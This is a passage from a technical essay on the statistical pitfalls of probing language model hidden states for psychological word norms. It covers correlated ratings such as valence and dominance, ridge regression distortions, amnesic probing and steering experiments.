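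It is better to treat the words as the sample. *SCRIBE* computes its confidence intervals with a bootstrap over items, drawing items at random with replacement many times and recalculating the score each time. *The Grounding Gap* instead resamples ten runs of each model, which shows how much a score varies between runs with the same words, but not how much it would change with other words.

When the question is whether layer B beats layer A, the two probes should predict the same test words. Each word then contributes a difference between two squared errors:

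$$d_i=\frac{(y_i-\hat y_{A,i})^2-(y_i-\hat y_{B,i})^2}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}$$

The average of these differences is the gain in R². If their standard deviation is 0.6, the standard error is about .009 with 4,000 test words and .021 with 800, so a gain of .027 would be convincing with 4,000 words but not with 800. Pairing the errors helps because a word with an odd rating is hard for both probes, and most of that difficulty cancels. This standard error still treats the fitted weights as fixed. To include variation from the choice of training words, the researcher has to resample the words before fitting, keeping all copies of a word on the same side of the split.

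Picking the best layer adds another bias, because the highest of many noisy scores is likely to be too high. The bias is larger with 65 layers than with 25, which favours deep models. Choosing the layer on one set of words and scoring it on another removes the bias. The bootstrap can also show how often each layer scores highest. If ten layers share first place across the resamples, the data don't support calling any one of them the best.

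If the two representations are equally good, testing 292 norms at the 5% level will still produce about 15 significant differences by chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps these false alarms to a chosen share of the reported differences, here 5%. The researcher sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than .05 times its rank divided by 292, and reports that difference and all those before it. The smallest *p*-value has to be below .00017 to pass on its own, but the threshold rises with each rank, so the procedure loses few real differences when there are many.

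Results on norms that measure nearly the same thing are not independent evidence. Tikhomirova and Wulff's targets include ten frequency norms and two norms each for valence, arousal and dominance. If context helps a probe predict one frequency norm, it will almost certainly help with the other nine, so a gain on all 58 norms is weaker evidence than 58 independent gains would be. Hussain and colleagues' significance tests have a similar weakness, because they treat the scores for norms in the same category as independent observations.

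Resampling the words once and recalculating the entire profile from that sample accounts for the overlap between norms. If an unusual set of words raises one frequency score, it raises the others in the same sample. Repeating this a thousand times gives the researcher an interval for every score and for any summary of the profile, such as the median gain or the number of norms on which one representation scores higher.

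## Correlated ratings and the question of which one was found

Two norms can score well in a profile because the representation encodes both properties, or because it encodes only one and the ratings are correlated. Suppose a representation encodes valence perfectly and contains nothing else about dominance. If the two ratings correlate at .7 and both have a variance of 1, the best prediction of dominance is .7 times valence, which gives an R² of .7² = .49. Someone who saw only this score would conclude that dominance is fairly readable.

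That correlation is realistic. Warriner and colleagues found a correlation of .717 between their valence and dominance ratings, and they doubt that the two are separate dimensions. Mohammad (2018), in *Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance*, had people pick the highest and lowest of four words at a time, and found a correlation of .488. In *An English list of trait words*, which covers personality words, the ratings of valence and social desirability are nearly identical.

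| Pair of norms | Source | Correlation | R² for one if only the other is encoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence, social desirability | *An English list of trait words* | .99 | .98 |
| Two word frequency counts | *An English list of trait words* | .81 | .66 |
| Valence, dominance | Warriner and colleagues | .717 | .51 |
| Valence, dominance | Mohammad | .488 | .24 |
| Valence, age of acquisition | Warriner and colleagues | −.233 | .05 |
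| Valence, familiarity | Warriner and colleagues | .206 | .04 |
| Valence, log frequency | Warriner and colleagues | .182 | .03 |

Pleasant words tend to be frequent, but a valence probe would reach an R² of only .03 if the representation encoded frequency alone. Frequency is a bigger problem for norms that measure how well people know a word. Tikhomirova and Wulff's familiarity category includes when people learn a word and how often they encounter it, so it overlaps with age of acquisition and frequency by definition.

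The same arithmetic can be applied to published scores. In *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space*, predictions from word vectors correlated with Warriner and colleagues' valence ratings at .73. If those predictions were related to dominance only through valence, they would correlate with dominance ratings at about .55, allowing for noise in the valence ratings. The dominance probe reached .67, so the vectors probably contain some information about dominance beyond valence. Likewise, Hussain and colleagues found that adding word associations to text vectors raised R² for valence by .05 more than adding more text did. If dominance benefited only through valence, the corresponding difference for dominance would be about .03, but it was .08.

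### Discriminant validity

Psychologists have long had this problem with their own tests. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) distinguishes two kinds of evidence that a test measures what its name suggests. Convergent validity means that the test agrees with independent measures of the same trait, and discriminant validity means that it does not correlate too highly with tests of other traits.

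Tests can correlate too highly because they share a method. A rater with a good general impression of someone may rate everything about that person highly, which is called a halo effect. Campbell and Fiske mention ratings of teachers in which intelligence and voice quality correlated at .63. In another study, schoolchildren's ratings of each other's courtesy and honesty correlated at .74, while their ratings of courtesy correlated at only .13 with a word-association test of courtesy.

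Campbell and Fiske separate traits from methods by measuring several traits with several methods and putting all the correlations in one matrix. Two measures of the same trait should correlate clearly above zero, and more highly than measures of different traits do, even when those share a method. The traits should also correlate with each other in the same pattern under every method.

The two English norms make a small matrix of this kind. On the 13,915 words they share, the valence ratings from the two norms correlate at .814 and the dominance ratings at .326. Valence passes because its correlation is higher than the correlation between valence and dominance within either norm (.717 and .463), while dominance fails because its correlation is lower than both. Correcting for the published reliabilities raises the dominance correlation to only .39, so noise is not the main reason it fails.

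The instructions to raters suggest a better explanation. Warriner and colleagues asked people how much in control they felt while reading a word, while Mohammad asked which words people associate with power and control. Lightning is powerful, but it makes people feel less in control, and its average dominance rating was only 4.00 out of 9 in Bradley and Lang's older norms. For the 2025 version of the lexicon, Mohammad also told raters that dominance is "not about sentiment", since a flower petal is positive but weak and a tyrant is negative but strong.

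Warriner and colleagues' dominance ratings correlate only weakly with Mohammad's, so a probe that predicted the first set perfectly would reach an R² of at most .11 on the second. A claim that dominance is linearly readable should therefore specify which ratings were used.

### Predicting what valence leaves over

The most direct test for a dominance probe is to remove valence from its target. The researcher predicts dominance from valence on the training words, subtracts the prediction from every word's dominance rating, and trains a probe on the remainder:

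$$u = y_D - r\,y_V$$

Here *y*<sub>D</sub> and *y*<sub>V</sub> are the two ratings, both with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and *r* is their correlation. A word gets a high *u* if its dominance is high for its valence. A representation of valence alone should score about 0 on *u*, so a clearly positive score shows that the representation contains other information related to the dominance ratings. That information could still be about a third property, such as physical size.

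The remainder is noisier than the original norm. Subtracting valence removes much of the real variation in dominance but none of its noise, and it adds some of the noise in the valence ratings. If ρ<sub>D</sub> and ρ<sub>V</sub> are the two reliabilities and the errors are independent, the reliability of *u* is

$$\rho_u = 1-\frac{(1-\rho_D)+r^2(1-\rho_V)}{1-r^2}$$

In Warriner and colleagues' norms, the reliability of dominance after valence is removed is .68 using the corrected reliabilities (.870 for dominance and .955 for valence) and .44 using the published ones (.770 and .914). A score of .30 on the remainder is therefore a much better result than .30 on dominance itself. The test does not work for near-duplicate ratings. For example, removing valence from social desirability leaves 2% of the variance, most of which is probably noise.

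Noise in the valence ratings is also a problem because it makes the slope *r* too shallow, which leaves some real valence in *u*. This hardly matters at a reliability of .955, where a representation of valence alone would score .002. If the reliability were .70 and the correlation still .717, the same representation would score .14, even though it contained nothing else about dominance.

The subtraction also removes only the linear part of the relation between ratings. If the target were arousal, its curved relation to valence would remain, and a flexible probe could recover it, as the boosted trees did with molecular composition. Subtracting a multiple of squared valence as well would remove most of this curved relation.

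A score of 0 on *u* is harder to interpret than a positive one. The regression assigns everything that valence and dominance share to valence, but feeling in control may be part of what makes a word pleasant. Regressing dominance out of valence would assign the shared part to dominance instead. The test can therefore show that a representation encodes more than valence, but not which rating the shared part belongs to.

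### Words and texts where the ratings come apart

Another approach is to leave the ratings unchanged and select words so that valence no longer predicts dominance. The researcher picks equal numbers of pleasant and strong, pleasant and weak, unpleasant and strong, and unpleasant and weak words. *LexOPS* describes software for selecting words this way, with the Glasgow norms and Warriner and colleagues' norms built in.

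On such words, the predictions of a probe that relies only on valence do not correlate with dominance. Its R² is about −.51 because it still predicts high dominance for every pleasant word. A probe that detects dominance separately from valence keeps most of its score.

The test is limited mainly by a shortage of suitable words. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, about 3,400 of Warriner and colleagues' 13,915 words are above average on one rating and below average on the other. Only about 11 are at least one standard deviation above average on one and at least one below on the other. The test therefore has to use mild contrasts, some of which arise by chance from who rated the word. A word that seems unusually weak for its pleasantness will often seem less so to new raters. Using half of the raters to choose the words and the other half's averages to score the probe avoids this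 bias.

Klein (2026, *Decodability Is Not Validity*) shows why accuracy on ordinary data can't replace such tests. Suppose one probe outputs the target, *T*, and another outputs *T* + 0.5*N*, where *N* is a correlated property and *T* and *N* are each 0 or 1. The second probe gives every positive case at least 1 and every negative case at most 0.5. Both probes therefore rank all positives above all negatives and have a perfect AUROC, even though the second probe's score also depends on *N*.

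Klein trained linear probes on hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. One task was to classify whether a restaurant review was positive about the service, with its opinion of the food as the nuisance variable. The two opinions agreed in 90% of the training reviews. Klein then used versions of the reviews in which people had changed only the opinion of the food, and measured how far the "service" score moved as a share of the gap between the scores for positive and negative service.

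The probes for Qwen that were statistically as accurate as the best one moved by .54 to .83 of the gap. All the probes close to the best in accuracy responded strongly when the service opinion changed, so testing only whether a probe responds to its own target would not have distinguished them.

The cause was mostly the training data. Klein also trained probes for negative sentiment in product reviews, with first-person wording ("I", "my") as the nuisance. Negative and positive reviews use such wording about equally often. When Klein sampled the training reviews so that negative sentiment and first-person wording were correlated, first-person wording typically shifted the probes' scores by .12 to .17 of the gap. With balanced training data, the systematic effect mostly disappeared, although in the restaurant task the scores of single reviews still shifted by a median of .25, with increases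 and decreases largely cancelling out.

Probes for word norms normally learn from correlated data too, since the ratings themselves are correlated. A researcher could instead fit the dominance probe on a balanced set of words, but it would contain fewer words. Klein's method suits norms for sentences better, because it is possible to edit a sentence, but not a word, to change only its valence. Even sentence edits are imperfect, and the two language models that Klein used to check them often disagreed. The test also covers only the nuisance variable that the researcher thought of.

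### Scoring each probe on the wrong target

The remaining test needs no new ratings or words. The researcher correlates each probe's held-out predictions with every set of ratings, including those the probe was not trained on. If the representation encodes only valence, the dominance probe's predictions are just rescaled valence, so they correlate more with the valence ratings than with the dominance ratings. If the predictions of the dominance and valence probes each correlate most with the ratings that probe was trained on, the two probes have probably found different things.

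A high correlation with the wrong target does not by itself mean that a probe has failed. A perfect dominance probe would correlate with valence at over .7, because dominance ratings themselves correlate with valence that strongly. The reliability of the norms also affects these correlations.

*Don't Ask* (2026) makes a related comparison for language models' numeric ratings of themselves, testing whether two ratings correlate because the matching probes do. In four of six pairs, the correlation between the probes did not explain the correlation between the ratings. Ratings of wellbeing and focus correlated at .42, for example, but the two probes correlated at −.05 at one position in the text and .16 at another.

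Ridge regression can also make a probe's predictions for different targets too similar. A recent study of questionnaires measured how large this effect can be.

### Sixteen subscales and 272 students

*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (Hsu, Chou and Chen, 2026) used the answers of 272 Taiwanese students to seven questionnaires on empathy, mood, peace of mind, personality, self-image, life satisfaction and loneliness. The questionnaires have 114 items, which form 16 subscales. The researchers gave a model one student's answers to one questionnaire and had it answer the other six as that student would. They repeated this for every student and every starting questionnaire, on 14 versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5.

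They then compared the correlations among the 16 subscales in the models' answers with those in the students' answers. Their main measure was the slope of a line predicting each model's correlations from the human ones. A slope of 1.5 means that where two human correlations differ by .2, the model's differ by .3. Small models generally had slopes below 1, while large ones had slopes above 1, exaggerating the human pattern.

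Noise in the human answers weakens human correlations, so part of this exaggeration could be an artefact. Correcting for noise in the seven whole questionnaires still left slopes of 1.19 to 1.39 for models with at least 7 billion parameters. Applying the same correction to all 16 subscales gave an average of 0.79. Hsu and colleagues distrust that figure because some subscales have only two items and estimated reliabilities as low as 0.30, which can make the correction too strong.

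For nine of the models, they trained ridge probes to predict students' responses from the hidden state at the last token before each answer. They then averaged the predicted responses into subscale scores and computed the same correlations and slopes.

| Model | Slope of the model's answers | Slope of the probes' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B Instruct | 0.52 | 1.47 |
| Qwen 3B Instruct | 0.64 | 1.38 |
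| Llama 8B Base | 1.00 | 1.63 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 1.35 | 1.70 |
| Qwen 14B Base | 1.28 | 1.70 |
| Qwen 14B Instruct | 1.53 | 1.77 |

Over all nine models, the answers had slopes of 0.52 to 1.53 and the probes 1.38 to 1.77. These slopes aren't directly comparable, because the probes predict fractions and the models answer in whole numbers. Rounding the probes' predictions lowered their average slope from 1.60 to 0.71, below the 1.01 average for the models' own answers. The probes' higher slopes therefore don't show that even the smallest models exaggerate the human pattern internally and lose it on the way to the output.

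Shuffling controls show that the probes used information about individual students. In Llama 8B Instruct, assigning the hidden states to the wrong students reduced the slope from 1.70 to 0.25. In a separate control, probes that predicted subscale scores directly had a slope of 1.96. Shuffling the students' scores 100 times gave an average slope of 0.70, and none of the shuffles reached 1.96.

The 0.70 is surprisingly high for probes with nothing to learn. A ridge prediction is a weighted sum of the training students' scores, and for a given penalty the weights depend only on the hidden states. So if two subscales correlate among the training students, their predictions tend to correlate too, even when the hidden states are unrelated to the scores. This would explain the 0.70 if each shuffle kept a student's 16 scores together.

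The probes were trained on human answers, so it is also less impressive that they reproduce the human pattern of correlations. Hsu and colleagues have another measure that avoids this problem. For each subscale, they set its answers in the prompt to the maximum or the minimum, randomised all the others, and took the difference between the average hidden states for the two settings. The similarities among the resulting 16 directions correlated with the human correlations at .66 in Qwen 14B Instruct but only .13 in Qwen 14B Base. The probes' predictions matched the human pattern almost equally well in both models, at .84 and .82.

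### The synthetic control

Shuffling destroys the relation between students and hidden states, so it can't show whether the probes exaggerate a relation that exists. To test this, Hsu and colleagues made artificial data with known correlations. They used the human correlations to generate 16 scores for each of 272 imaginary people, turned each person's scores into a vector of up to 5,120 numbers with a random matrix, and added noise. They then ran the same ridge procedure. A procedure that preserved the known correlations would give a slope of 1.

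| Signal-to-noise ratio | Slope with 896 numbers | Slope with 5,120 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 1.16 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 1.22 | 1.14 |
| 0.3 | 1.32 | 1.31 |
| 0.1 | 1.39 | 1.56 |

The procedure always exaggerated the correlations, by about half in the worst case. It still preserved their pattern, since the recovered and true values correlated at .97 or higher, so a good match in pattern does not show that the slope is right.

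The exaggeration arises because ridge shrinks some directions more than others. Suppose 100 people have two scores, each with a variance of 1, that correlate at .3. A representation stores the sum and the difference of the scores, each divided by √2 to keep the scale, along two directions at right angles. The sum has a variance of 1 + .3 = 1.3 and the difference 1 − .3 = 0.7. Multiplying these variances by the number of people gives *d*² values of 130 and 70. Ridge keeps *d*²/(*d*² + α) of each direction, so it keeps more of what the two scores share than of what separates them.

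| α | Share of the sum kept | Share of the difference kept | Correlation of the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | .30 |
| 10 | .93 | .88 | .35 |
| 30 | .81 | .70 | .43 |
| 100 | .57 | .41 | .56 |

At α = 30, the predicted sum has a variance of .81² × 1.3 = 0.86 and the predicted difference has a variance of .70² × 0.7 = 0.34. The correlation of the predictions is the difference between these variances divided by their total, (0.86 − 0.34)/(0.86 + 0.34) = .43. For scores that correlate at −.3, the sum and difference switch roles and the result is −.43. Positive and negative correlations both move away from zero, which makes the slope steeper than 1.

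Removing the penalty would not solve the problem, because noise in the representation has a similar effect. The best prediction from noisy data also shrinks the weaker direction more. Noise with a variance of 1 along each direction would raise .30 to .44.

A stronger penalty doesn't always make the effect larger. In Llama 8B Instruct, the slope rose from 0.98 at a penalty of 0.01 to 1.81 at 100, then fell to 0.44 at 10,000. At 10,000, the weights are so close to zero that small differences between the averages of the training folds probably account for much of the variation in the predictions.

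For valence and dominance, the distortion could be large. With 100 words, ratings that correlate at .717, perfect encoding of both ratings and α = 30, the two probes' predictions would correlate at .90, while the dominance probe's R² would still be .94. The representation would separate the two ratings perfectly, but someone who looked only at the correlation between predictions might conclude that it barely separates them.

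### The adjusted slopes

Hsu and colleagues used the artificial data to estimate how much of each model's slope came from the procedure. This required the signal-to-noise ratio of the hidden states, which they could not measure directly, so they substituted the reliability of the 16 directions from their other measure. The resulting baselines ranged from 1.11 to 1.48. Subtracting them from the probe slopes left differences of −0.09 to 0.66. A difference of 0 means no exaggeration beyond that of the procedure.

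Qwen 3B Instruct has the lowest value. Its probe slope of 1.38 is below its baseline of 1.48, so there is no longer any evidence of an exaggerated pattern in its hidden states. Qwen 14B Instruct has the highest value. Across the nine models, the adjusted slopes correlated at .88 with the slopes of the models' answers, compared with .91 before the adjustment.

The researchers warn that the adjusted slopes are only approximate, because the reliability comes from a different procedure with different prompts. A matched correction would need the reliability of the probes' own predictions. The choice of stand-in matters a lot, because the adjusted slopes span a range of 0.75 and the original ones only 0.39, so much of the difference between models comes from the baselines. There is good evidence that ridge exaggerated the correlations, but only weak evidence of how much exaggeration remains in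 any one model.

The same control would work for word norms. A researcher could generate artificial ratings with the same correlations as the real ones, embed them in noise, and run the probes to see how similar the predictions for valence and dominance are when the representation encodes both.

### How many things 292 norms measure

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the simplest model of overlapping measures, in which many observed scores depend on a smaller number of underlying factors. For word norms, the rating *y*<sub>j</sub> on norm *j* would be

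$$y_j=\sum_k \lambda_{jk}f_k+e_j$$

where *f*<sub>k</sub> is the word's value on factor *k*, λ<sub>jk</sub> is how strongly the norm depends on that factor, and *e*<sub>j</sub> is whatever is specific to the norm, including noise. If the factors are uncorrelated, the representation encodes each one with a score of *R*²<sub>k</sub>, and it contains nothing about the specific parts, then

$$R^2_j=\sum_k\lambda_{jk}^2R^2_k$$

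Suppose a representation encodes one factor, pleasantness, with an R² of .80. A norm with λ = .9 then scores .65, and a norm with λ = .7 scores .39. This gap comes from the norms' different λ values and would appear in any representation of pleasantness, however good. If two representations differ only in how well they encode pleasantness, they will differ on every norm that depends on it, so a long list of such differences reflects a single difference between the representations.

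A rough count of the separate dimensions in a set of *n* norms is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n^2}{\sum_{i,j} r_{ij}^2}$$

where the sum covers all pairs, including each norm with itself. Uncorrelated norms give *n*, and identical ones give 1. If the ten frequency norms in Tikhomirova and Wulff's study all correlated at .81, like the two counts in the table above, they would amount to about 1.4 norms. Valence, arousal and dominance amount to 2.2 in Warriner and colleagues' ratings and 2.4 in Mohammad's.

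The 27 categories of Hussain and colleagues are a better guide than 292 to the number of separate findings, but they still overlap. For example, valence, dominance and emotion are separate categories, as are frequency, familiarity and age of acquisition.

A profile of 292 scores therefore contains a smaller number of distinct measurements, each repeated as often as psychologists happened to collect norms for it. An average over the profile gives more weight to the measurements repeated most often. In Tikhomirova and Wulff's 58 norms, frequency counts ten times and concreteness once, so encoding frequency well can raise a representation's average more than encoding concreteness well. Averaging within groups of correlated norms first would reduce this imbalance. The residual test is still needed for the part of each norm that is not shared with its group, because a representation could encode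 every shared factor well and contain nothing that distinguishes the norms within a group.

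## Whether the model uses what a probe can read

A norm can score well in a profile, even after every correction for noise and overlap, without affecting the model's output. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, valence and frequency, and the next layer multiplies valence by zero. A valence probe on this hidden state scores 1, but changing valence cannot change the output.

There are two common reasons why a network might carry information it doesn't use. The information may be correlated with something useful, as familiarity is with frequency. Or it may be left over from the input, because training rewards good predictions and does little to remove what the model doesn't need.

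### Properties the task did not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed the leftover problem by training networks on a task where one property was useless. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. To test tense, they kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on an equally large ordinary sample. They then trained probes to tell past from present in other sentences.

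For a network that averages its hidden states over the sentence, the probe was right 82.8% of the time when tense had been useless and 82.9% when it might have been useful. Guessing would give 50%. The results for singular and plural subjects and objects were similar. (These probes had a hidden layer, so they weren't linear.)

Much of the information came from the GloVe vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, the same two accuracies fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance. In an artificial version of the task, the networks had to compare the first letters of two strings of *a*s and *b*s. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a *c* into half the strings at random. Probes detected the *c* well above chance, though less well in smaller networks.

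Probes can also miss information that the model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the parts of the representation that cover the objects changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. In the final layer, probes could read the count from those parts, but replacing them no longer affected the answer.

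### Removing a direction

To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers can remove it and watch the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with the language model BERT:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the hidden states.
2. Subtract from every hidden state its component along each direction that the classifier uses.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.
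4. Let the model predict words from the altered states.

Any damage to the hidden states can hurt the predictions, so one control was to remove the same number of random directions. Another was to give the true labels back to the model and retrain its output layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing labels are enough to explain the drop.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed (%) | Word accuracy, random directions removed (%) |
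|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly before any information was removed, which was easy because it could see them. Removing part-of-speech information lowered its accuracy far more than removing random directions. Removing phrase boundaries did not lower it, although probes could read them well. When BERT had to predict hidden words, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for random directions, so BERT may use this information a little for that task.

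Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance to the model's output. With only six properties, a rank correlation must reach about .89 to be statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated in general. The result for phrase boundaries is better evidence, because one clear case is enough to show that a property a probe can read can be unimportant to the output.

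The method's weakness is the number of directions it removes. BERT's hidden states have only 768 numbers, so removing 738 directions leaves very little of anything. The cause is the difference between a probe's weights and the pattern in the vectors. Take again the vectors that store valence plus frequency, *v* + *f*, in one number and *f* in the other. Removing the direction of the best probe's weights, (1, −1), gives

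$$(v+f,\ f)\ \to\ \left(f+\tfrac{v}{2},\ f+\tfrac{v}{2}\right)$$

Both numbers now contain valence, so the next probe detects it again along (1, 1). Removing that direction too leaves (0, 0), which erases frequency as well. If we instead remove (1, 0), the direction in which the vectors covary with valence, we get (0, *f*) in a single step, with valence gone and frequency intact.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the BERT experiment with methods of this second kind. Mean projection removes the difference between each class's average and the average of the rest. LEACE also uses the labels, and provably removes everything a linear probe could use. This table gives word accuracy after removing the property, followed by accuracy after removing the same number of random directions.

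| Method | Grammatical relation (%) | 45 tags (%) | 12 tags (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated classifiers | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

In two of the three cases that used repeated classifiers, removing random directions did more damage than removing the ones the classifiers found, so those results are not evidence about grammar. The newer methods removed at most 45 directions, and removing random directions instead had little effect. Their results still support the conclusion that BERT uses part of speech, but the effect is 23 to 29 points rather than 80. The layer where the effect is largest can also depend on the method. In *LEACE* (2023), it was layer 11 when part of speech was removed with LEACE and layer 6 when it was removed with repeated classifiers, which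 took out 360 dimensions.

If removing a direction causes a larger drop in performance than removing a random one, this shows that the later layers use that direction, but they may use it for something correlated with the property. For example, if pleasant words tend to be frequent, removing the direction that covaries with valence also removes some information about word frequency, which may cause the drop.

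The absence of a drop is hard to interpret too. The model may have finished using the property in earlier layers, as Elazar and colleagues suspect for phrase boundaries. A linear removal leaves nonlinear traces that later layers could exploit. Some networks also have backup components that become active only when another component fails, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) note in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

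Even when a probe's direction affects the output, the model may leave much of what the probe reads unused. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) analysed a probe for whether a statement is true. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a long list, here 16,384. They ranked these directions twice, by how closely each aligns with the probe's weights and by how sensitive the model's answer of "True" or "False" is to it. The top 200 in each ranking shared only 22 directions, though this is more than the 2 or so expected by chance.

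Removing 16 shared directions flipped 13% of Gemma-2-9B's answers, compared with 6% for 16 directions that only the probe relied on and 1% for random ones. Removing 54 shared directions flipped 27%. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the directions on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the figures were 12%, 8.5% and 1%. The order was the same, but the gap between shared and probe-only directions fell from 7 percentage points to 3.5.

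### Steering along a direction

Steering adds to the hidden state instead of removing something from it:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Here *v* is a direction, such as a probe's weights or the difference between two class averages, and α, which is unrelated to the ridge penalty, sets the strength and sign of the change. The researcher chooses a layer and a set of tokens, lets the model continue from the altered state, and checks whether the output changes as expected from the property's name.

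Chen and colleagues used a related method to test their geography probes. They used a probe's gradients to change a city's hidden state so that the probe's prediction moved closer to the city's true location. The model then predicted the city's country more accurately, and it did so less accurately when they changed the state in the opposite direction. The edits added part of the answer to the hidden state, but this could improve accuracy only if the later layers responded to that information.

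Steering can succeed even if the model never normally uses the direction. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this for patching, in which the researcher copies one text's position along a direction into the hidden state for another text. Suppose a hidden state has three numbers. The first differs between pleasant and unpleasant texts, but nothing later in the model uses it. The second is zero for every text. The output is twice the second number plus the third, so it normally depends only on the third.

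| State | Unread number | Dormant number | Used number | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant text | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unpleasant text | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Unpleasant text after patching | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The last row shows the result of patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two texts differ by √2 along this direction, so patching adds (1, 1, 0) to the unpleasant text's state. The output then exactly matches the pleasant text's, but the number the model uses for valence hasn't changed. Patching either of the first two numbers alone would not have changed the output.

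Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a feed-forward layer of a real network that had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Patching that direction alone cut the network's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer increased it by 8%.

This suggests checking that a single direction doesn't have more effect than the entire state that contains it. Makelov and colleagues consider the main hidden states less prone to the illusion than the inside of a feed-forward layer. But *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that the direction they present as a genuine success there also has more effect than the whole state. The check concerns the size of an effect, so failing it doesn't prove the direction is wrong.

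Plain steering has this problem at least as much, because the researcher can add any amount of a dormant direction. A difference between class averages should contain little of that direction, since the dormant number is the same in both classes. Probe weights offer less protection. In the example with valence and frequency, moving a vector by one unit along the weights (1, −1) raises valence by 2 and lowers frequency by 1, so either could be the reason for a change in the output.

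A failure to steer is also ambiguous. The researcher may have chosen the wrong layer, steered too few tokens or steered too weakly, or other text in the prompt may have had a stronger influence.

### The Big Five and 406 fictional characters

In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) looked for a direction in Llama 3.3 70B for each trait in the Big Five, a standard description of personality: extraversion, emotional stability, conscientiousness, agreeableness and openness. They used the same directions to read the traits and to steer the model.

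They had Llama answer a 50-item personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, instead of recruiting people. Llama gave a rating and a short explanation for every item. On the item about feeling little concern for others, it disagreed as Tony Soprano, talking about loyalty to his family, and strongly agreed as Logan Roy. They used the ratings to score each character on five traits, and the explanations as the character's description.

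Frising and Balcells then told the model to respond in keeping with a character description and asked it ten questions, some personal ("Describe a situation where you had to make a difficult decision") and some not ("What are the primary colors?"). At every layer, they recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, the average over the prompt, and the average over the answer. For each trait and layer, they averaged the states of all characters with the same score and fitted an ordinary linear regression to predict the scores from these averages.

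Each trait has ten items rated from 1 to 5, which allows at most 41 different scores. A regression for one question therefore has at most 41 points to fit with 8,192 weights and can generally fit them perfectly, so a good fit would not show that the directions capture the trait. The test on new material is more informative. When the model was given adjectives that earlier personality research had linked to the high or low end of each trait, the directions separated the two groups cleanly, best in the middle to late layers.

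In the steering test, the model had to pick the five statements that fit it best from a list of ten, five extraverted ("I am the life of the party") and five introverted ("I don't talk a lot"). With the direction from the averaged prompt, its choices moved steadily from introverted to extraverted as the steering strength increased. The direction from the averaged answer was less reliable. At strengths above 0.4 or below -0.4, the model produced gibberish.

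The last-token direction did not steer reliably, although last-token directions had separated the adjectives so well. The best direction for reading was therefore not the best for steering. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for emotion, where the best layer for reading differed from the best layer for steering.

When the prompt described an extraverted character, steering no longer had any effect, and the model chose extraverted statements at every steering strength. Frising and Balcells saw little change in open-ended answers, though they judged this by reading the answers and note that a reply to a customer may show little personality. The steering test was also narrow, since five of its ten statements came from the questionnaire used for the trait scores.

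### Labels written by the model

The trait scores used as regression targets are Llama's own ratings of the characters. If Llama rates Tony Soprano as kinder than viewers do, the probe is trained to predict that kinder rating and counted as accurate when it does. The descriptions add to the circularity because they contain Llama's explanations of the answers that make up the score, so a probe can succeed by detecting what the prompt practically states.

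Frising and Balcells found that the characters' scores fell within the range of scores from 300,000 people who had taken the questionnaire. This makes the scores plausible but doesn't show that they are right for each character. The adjectives are a better safeguard, because their links to the traits come from research on people. A stronger safeguard would be to have people rate the same characters and test the probes on those ratings.

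Labels generated by the model itself are the right target for testing whether its hidden states contain its own judgement of a character, but they can't show that it represents personality as people perceive it.

### Perfect probes that rarely steer best

In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) had more success with open-ended text. They steered 14 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters along the same five traits (with neuroticism in place of emotional stability). For each trait, they generated 500 first-person statements that express it and 500 that express its opposite. They recorded hidden states both when the model spoke a statement as if describing itself and when it answered "Yes" or "No" to whether the statement described it.

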